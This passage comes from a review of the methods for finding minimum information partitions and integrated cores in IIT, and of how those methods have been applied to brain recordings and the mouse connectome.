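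Toker and Sommer propose a different search that uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups of similar size with weak connections between them. The search has three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of elements and treat the correlations as the connection strengths of a network.
2. Produce about 2,000 versions of this network by changing how steeply strength rises with correlation and by deleting connections below various thresholds. Use spectral clustering to cut each version in two.
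3. Calculate normalised ΦG across each resulting cut and choose the lowest.

This search found the best cut in 95 of the 100 simulated networks and 113 of the 224 monkey datasets. When it missed in the monkey data, it usually came close, and its normalised ΦG averaged no more than 0.0002 bits above the minimum across each monkey's datasets. The number of candidate cuts doesn't depend on the size of the system, so the running time grows slowly. But for networks of 10 to 14 nodes, checking every cut is faster.

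For larger systems, Toker and Sommer built networks of 50 to 300 nodes and cut each one in half, so that they knew where the MIP should be. The average difference between normalised ΦG at the chosen cut and at the true one was below 0.001 bits at every size. The chosen cuts matched the true ones less closely in larger networks. The Rand index exceeded 0.8 in 39 of 40 networks with 100 nodes but in only 10 of 40 with 300 nodes. Toker and Sommer suggest that the larger networks had several cuts with almost no information loss.

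They also searched the full set of 125 electrodes from each monkey. Queyranne's algorithm had not finished after two weeks, and they stopped replica exchange Monte Carlo after 10 days, before it had converged. Its six parallel searches had produced six candidate cuts for each monkey. Spectral clustering found a better cut than all six for the second monkey, George, and a better cut than four of the six for Chibi. Chibi's other two cuts were better than the spectral clustering cut by 0.0002 bits. There was no exhaustive search to compare against, so these results show only that spectral clustering did about as well as, or better than, an unfinished random search.

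Besides removing submodularity, normalisation makes it harder to justify considering only bipartitions. Kitazono and colleagues note that, without normalisation, dividing a system into more parts increases the information loss, so the MIP is always a bipartition. With normalisation, a partition into three or more parts may score lower. IIT 4.0 considers such partitions, and *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the complexity of its search as O(n!), which grows faster than exponentially.

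The entropy of a continuous variable can also be negative, which leads Kitazono and colleagues to reject this form of normalisation for their data. A Gaussian signal with a variance of 0.01 when measured in millivolts has an entropy of −0.88 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In microvolts, the same signal has an entropy of 6.02 nats. ΦG does not depend on the units, but normalised ΦG does, so a change of units can change which cut is the MIP. Dividing by a negative entropy also gives larger losses lower scores.

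Normalisation can also make results unstable. *Measuring Integrated Information* notes that normalising factors can cause problems when a system's parameters change gradually, and can introduce numerical errors. The paper avoids these problems by comparing only cuts that divide a system into equal halves, but this rules out any MIP with unequal parts. Kitazono and colleagues regard whether and how to normalise as open questions. Until researchers settle them, a search's accuracy figure is meaningful only together with the function being minimised.

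### Software and newer methods

The *Practical PHI Toolbox*, a free MATLAB package, calculates the practical measures and finds the MIP with Queyranne's algorithm, using code by Hidaka. Kitazono and colleagues released MATLAB code that runs HPC on wiring diagrams. A toolbox from Toker and Sommer includes spectral clustering, Queyranne's algorithm and replica exchange Monte Carlo, so users can compare all three on the same Gaussian data.

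Bailey and Schneider (2026), in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, go further than Toker and Sommer in replacing Φ with properties of a network. They calculate the mutual information between every pair of elements, use a spectral method to choose one cut, and report the fraction of the total pairwise mutual information that crosses it. They never calculate Φ, and they have not compared their results with exact values for small systems. In a simulation of 50 unconnected oscillators, this fraction stayed well above zero, partly because each estimate used only ten time steps. When all the oscillators were perfectly synchronized, many cuts were almost equally good, and the fraction fluctuated even though the strength of the interactions had not changed.

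*GeoMIP* (2026) stays closer to IIT. It uses the mathematics of IIT 3.0 and needs a table of transition probabilities, so it is an alternative to PyPhi rather than to Queyranne's algorithm. It treats each state of a system of on/off elements as a corner of a cube with one dimension per element, then scores moves between corners and uses the scores to pick out promising cuts. It ran 165 to 326 times faster than PyPhi and chose the same partition in 98% to 100% of cases. Versions that use further shortcuts can handle about 25 elements. The cuts it considers can place an element's past and present on different sides, so a system of n elements has 2^(2n−1) − 1 of them, and each added element roughly quadruples the number. If the time for an exhaustive search grows at the same rate, a 326-fold speedup allows only about four more elements in the same time.

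## What the algorithms found in brain networks

Researchers have run HPC, the algorithm that searches for complexes, on recordings from monkeys, mice, people and cultured neurons, and on a map of the mouse brain's wiring. These studies looked for subsystems that cannot be split without losing a lot of mutual information or connection strength. None of them calculated IIT's own Φ. The location of the subsystems depends partly on the measure used.

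### Stable complexes in monkeys

The 2020 paper that introduced HPC applied it to electrical recordings from the surface of monkeys' brains. Kitazono and colleagues had used the same kind of data in 2018 to check the search for the MIP. With mutual information as the loss, HPC found characteristic complexes that remained stable over time. Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, place these complexes towards the back of the brain.

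HPC finds at least one complex in almost any recording, because mutual information estimated from finite data is almost never exactly zero and so the whole system nearly always qualifies. It is therefore worth checking whether the smaller complexes are stable. If they reflected only noise, they would change from one stretch of the recording to the next.

A stable complex may still be unrelated to consciousness. In an earlier study of human brain scans, Onoda and Akama found that complexes based on mutual information kept the same layout after people fell asleep.

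### The case for two-way connections

Mutual information is the same whichever region influences the other. In their 2022 study, Kitazono and colleagues looked instead for cores with strong connections in both directions. They cite experiments suggesting that conscious perception requires both feedforward signals, which travel from the sense organs to later stages of processing, and feedback from later stages to earlier ones. The evidence covers vision, touch and hearing, and species from humans to flies. Feedback also fades during sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

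The retina, for example, sends signals to the brain but receives no feedback, and people who lose the use of their retinas in adulthood still have vivid visual dreams. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, shows that many neurons and connections are not enough for consciousness. It has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex and dense connections to the rest of the brain, yet damage to it has little effect on conscious experience.

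### Cores in the mouse brain's wiring

Kitazono and colleagues used a published connectome, or wiring map, that divides each half of the mouse brain into 213 regions, giving 426 nodes. The map includes the brainstem and cerebellum as well as the cortex, so regions that researchers consider irrelevant to consciousness could appear in the strongest cores. No region has connections in only one direction, so the method could not exclude any region outright and could only rank regions by coreness, the strength of the strongest complex containing each one.

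The three strongest complexes consisted almost entirely of isocortex, the layered tissue that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The only other regions were in the third complex, which included the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, and the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The fourth to ninth complexes added more isocortex, part of the entorhinal cortex, and parts of the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex. The cerebellum and brainstem had low coreness. Every strong complex included the same regions on both sides of the brain.

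The mouse connectome had five main complexes, but four of them were weak pairs of regions. Kitazono and colleagues conclude that the brain is close to one large module.

To find out whether direction mattered, they repeated the search using the total weight across each cut, regardless of direction, and the pattern largely disappeared. The second-strongest complex now included regions from every major division of the brain except the cerebellar cortex. The strongest contained the caudoputamen, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, because that region has a strong connection to the frontal pole of the cortex. The connection back is weak, so the caudoputamen had low coreness in the original analysis.

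They also tried s-core decomposition, a common way to find the core of a network. An s-core is the largest subnetwork in which every node's connections to the other members have a total weight of at least s. Raising s removes weakly connected nodes and leaves a more central core. In the mouse connectome, the s-cores were almost the same as the complexes found when connection direction was ignored. In the two-way analysis, a region's total connection weight was a poor guide to its coreness, so the strong complexes were not just collections of highly connected regions.

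S-cores and complexes can differ even when every link runs equally in both directions. Suppose A, B and C all connect to one another, as do D, E and F, and a single link joins C to D. Every link has a weight of 1 in each direction. Counting each two-way link once, every node has a total weight of at least 2, so the whole network is the most central s-core. HPC identifies the two triangles as separate main complexes because splitting either triangle breaks links with a total weight of 2, while separating the triangles from each other breaks only the link between C and D, which has a weight of 1.

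The controls show that the match with consciousness research depends on the direction of connections, but what counts as a match is partly a matter of judgement. Kitazono and colleagues count the brainstem's low coreness as agreement. Consciousness depends on the brainstem, but they regard it as a background condition, like a beating heart, rather than a direct contributor to experience. They treat the caudoputamen's high coreness in the control as a mismatch, although they cite work that questions whether this region is irrelevant to consciousness. They also acknowledge that little is known about the role in consciousness of the basolateral amygdala, which has the same coreness as the claustrum.

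Agreement with regions that researchers already consider important is a consistency check rather than a test of IIT. A core full of cerebellar regions would have cast doubt on the method or on the importance of two-way connections. But the result also fits several rival theories in which such connections matter. Recurrent processing theory, for example, holds that feedback makes perception conscious, and global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a widespread network amplifies it and makes it available across the brain.

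The measure is also a cut weight rather than Φ. It contains no information about neural activity, so a mouse has the same cores whether it is awake or under anaesthesia. Oizumi made a similar point in the University of Tokyo's press release about the study, *Pinpointing consciousness in animal brain using mouse “brain map”* (2022). He said that anatomical connections are static, while consciousness changes from moment to moment with neural activity, so locating consciousness at a given moment requires studying that activity directly.

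### Cores in human brain activity

In *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* (2025), Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues, with Oizumi as senior author, did this using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They used scans of 352 people at rest and during seven tasks, taken from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. They divided the brain into 232 regions, 200 of them in the cortex.

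fMRI does not show which region influences which, so they estimated this with transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from region X to region Y is the amount by which X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's next value once Y's own past is known:

T = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | X past, Y past).

They normalised the transfer entropy by dividing it by the information that the two pasts together provide about Y's next value. If the two pasts provide 0.5 bits and Y's past alone provides 0.4, the transfer entropy is 0.1 bits and the normalised value is 0.2. They pooled everyone's scans to build one network for each condition, kept the strongest 10% of possible links, and ran the same search as in the mouse study. They then averaged each region's coreness over the eight conditions.

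The estimated links are the main uncertainty, because transfer entropy can indicate a direct influence between two regions when a third region influences both. fMRI is also too slow to track individual feedforward and feedback signals, so Taguchi and colleagues recommend electrical recordings for this.

Cortical regions had much higher coreness than subcortical regions. Unlike in the mouse connectome, all thalamic regions had low coreness. Taguchi and colleagues attribute the difference between cortical and subcortical regions to weaker estimated influences within and from the subcortical regions. They leave open whether low coreness reflects how much those regions contribute to experience.

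Within the cortex, coreness was highest in areas for vision, touch and movement and in two networks involved in attention. A comparison with thousands of published fMRI studies linked high-coreness regions to topics such as eye movements and visual perception, and low-coreness regions to topics such as emotion and autobiographical memory. Coreness also correlated with a region's position on a scale from abstract thought to basic sensory processing (r = 0.397, 95% confidence interval 0.299 to 0.478, p = 0.0028). This pattern may arise because sensory and motor areas interact more strongly, or because two-way interactions involving higher areas come and go with the task, so averaging over eight conditions hides them.

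The most direct evidence about perception came from an earlier study of 67 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Doctors stimulated one site at a time and asked whether the person noticed any change, such as a visual effect, an emotion or a movement. For each of 17 cortical networks, Taguchi and colleagues compared the proportion of sites that produced an effect with the network's average coreness. The correlation was 0.462 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.755, p = 0.0863). With only 17 data points, it would have had to exceed 0.574 to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Taguchi and colleagues call the effect moderate but not statistically robust. They also caution that some people may have noticed a movement that the stimulation caused, in which case the stimulated region need not be involved in perception.

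The direction of connections mattered much less than in the mouse. When Taguchi and colleagues ignored it, the correlation with the stimulation results fell only from 0.462 to 0.419, a small change given the width of the confidence interval. The difference between cortex and deeper regions grew, accounting for 51% of the variation in coreness instead of 33%. The finding that cores are mainly cortical therefore does not depend on two-way connections, and it offers little evidence that such connections are especially important.

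### Waking and sleep

Taguchi and colleagues call comparing waking and unconscious states a crucial next step. Onoda and Akama had already attempted such a comparison in 2024, using the two-way cut measure from the mouse study. They first looked for a core common to all conditions in scans of 957 people from the Human Connectome Project. They estimated links between regions with Granger causality, which, like transfer entropy, measures how much one region's past helps predict another's activity. Their version also accounts for all other regions' pasts, which reduces the risk of mistaking a shared influence for a direct one.

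The two groups drew on the same collection of scans but found different cores:

| Analysis | Division of the brain | Links | Areas most prominent in the cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taguchi and colleagues | 232 regions | Transfer entropy, one pair at a time | Visual, sensorimotor and attention areas |
| Onoda and Akama | 100 cortical regions | Granger causality, allowing for other regions | Prefrontal, parietal and visual areas |
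| Onoda and Akama | 17 networks | Granger causality, allowing for other regions | Default mode network |

In Taguchi and colleagues' analysis, many of the low-coreness regions were in the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself. Onoda and Akama preferred the 100-region version because its cores were the most consistent across conditions, with an agreement score of 0.845 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They reasoned that people are conscious in every condition, so the core should not change. The core's stability is therefore partly a result of how they chose the regions. When they reduced the sampling rate to about one scan every two seconds, the score fell to about 0.4.

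The researchers then analysed scans of 33 volunteers who were awake or in light sleep, to check whether the same regions belonged to the core. In the original data, the pattern did not significantly match the common core in any state, including waking. They interpolated extra time points to bring the sampling rate close to that of the larger collection. In the resampled data, the correlation with the common core was 0.187 in mostly waking sessions (p = 0.013), −0.108 in sessions dominated by the lightest stage of sleep, and −0.060 in sessions dominated by the next stage.

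Onoda and Akama conclude that the core collapses at the start of sleep, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.187 means the common core accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation between regions even in waking sessions, so there was little agreement to lose. Interpolation adds no new measurements, and they say the result needs confirmation from scans with a higher sampling rate. The sessions also mixed different stages and included little deep sleep, when people are less likely to be having experiences.

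Geometric integrated information, ΦG, also fell between waking and the second stage of sleep, while mutual information did not change significantly. The fall in ΦG again appeared only in the resampled data. It was about as large outside the common core as inside it, so it does not show that the loss of integration is specific to the core.

Proponents of IIT expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, while global neuronal workspace theory emphasises the prefrontal cortex. Onoda and Akama's common core includes both, so its location does not decide between the two theories. They interpret it as partly consistent with each.

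More recent work suggests that the scale of the recording matters. Brain/MINDS's *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* (2026) describes a study, led by Masanori Murayama at RIKEN in Japan, that recorded individual neurons across several areas of the mouse cortex. During sleep and anaesthesia, the network split into more distinct groups of neurons, but the groups overlapped in space. At a coarser scale, there was no consistent difference from waking, according to Yokohama City University's summary of the study. The researchers measured modularity (how clearly a network divides into groups) rather than complexes, but a search that treats whole brain regions as single nodes could miss changes of this kind.

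### Cores and learning

Other groups have used the algorithms to study learning. In *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex*, Phi, Ishii and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from six mice that learned to associate two tones with water. One tone preceded water 70% of the time and the other 30%. The researchers used a fluorescent protein to make neural activity visible in 12 regions of the cortex. They used HPC with mutual information because they considered the signal too slow to estimate direction reliably.

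For each session, Phi and colleagues identified the core complex, another name for the main complex, and compared it with the mouse's response rate. This rate was the share of rewarded trials with the 70% tone in which the mouse licked around the time the water arrived. The core included the primary motor cortex in 76 of 80 sessions and the posterior parietal cortex, which helps combine information from the senses, in 38. In the first half of training, but not later, response rates were higher in sessions whose core included the posterior parietal cortex (p = 0.0182).

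Phi and colleagues tested several regions, which made it more likely that one would show a difference by chance. The result was significant only when they allowed a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that up to a tenth of such findings would be false on average. The test also treated sessions as independent, although two mice contributed 27 of the 38. Over the whole of training, the posterior parietal cortex was in the core in 15 of one mouse's 19 sessions but in none of another's eight. The test could therefore have picked up a difference between fast and slow learners that had nothing to do with the core. Phi and colleagues suggest inactivating the region to see how the core and the animals' performance change.

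In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), Mayama, Akita and colleagues applied the method to neurons growing in a dish. They ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures, delivering electrical pulses through 32 electrodes. Two hidden on/off signals determined how likely each electrode was to deliver a pulse. Over 100 sessions, the neurons' responses increasingly reflected the state of the hidden signals.

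Mayama and colleagues wanted to connect IIT with the free-energy principle, a theory that living things act and learn so as to minimise variational free energy. This quantity is lower when an internal model accounts for its inputs accurately without shifting far from its earlier beliefs. The size of that shift is called Bayesian surprise. To estimate integration, they calculated how much information each pair of recording sites carried jointly beyond what each site carried alone, used these values as link strengths, and found the main complex by repeated minimum cuts.

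The main complex's minimum-cut weight rose early in training and then fell or levelled off. It correlated strongly with Bayesian surprise (0.886 on average across experiments) and more weakly with accuracy (0.378). It also correlated positively with free energy (0.360), although some theorists expect integration to increase as free energy falls.

Variation in the neural responses could explain the strong link between average coreness and Bayesian surprise. Mayama and colleagues calculated both quantities from the same responses, and sessions with more varied responses tended to have higher Bayesian surprise (0.777) and higher average coreness (0.709). They limit their claims to measures inspired by IIT and do not present the results as evidence that the cultures were conscious.
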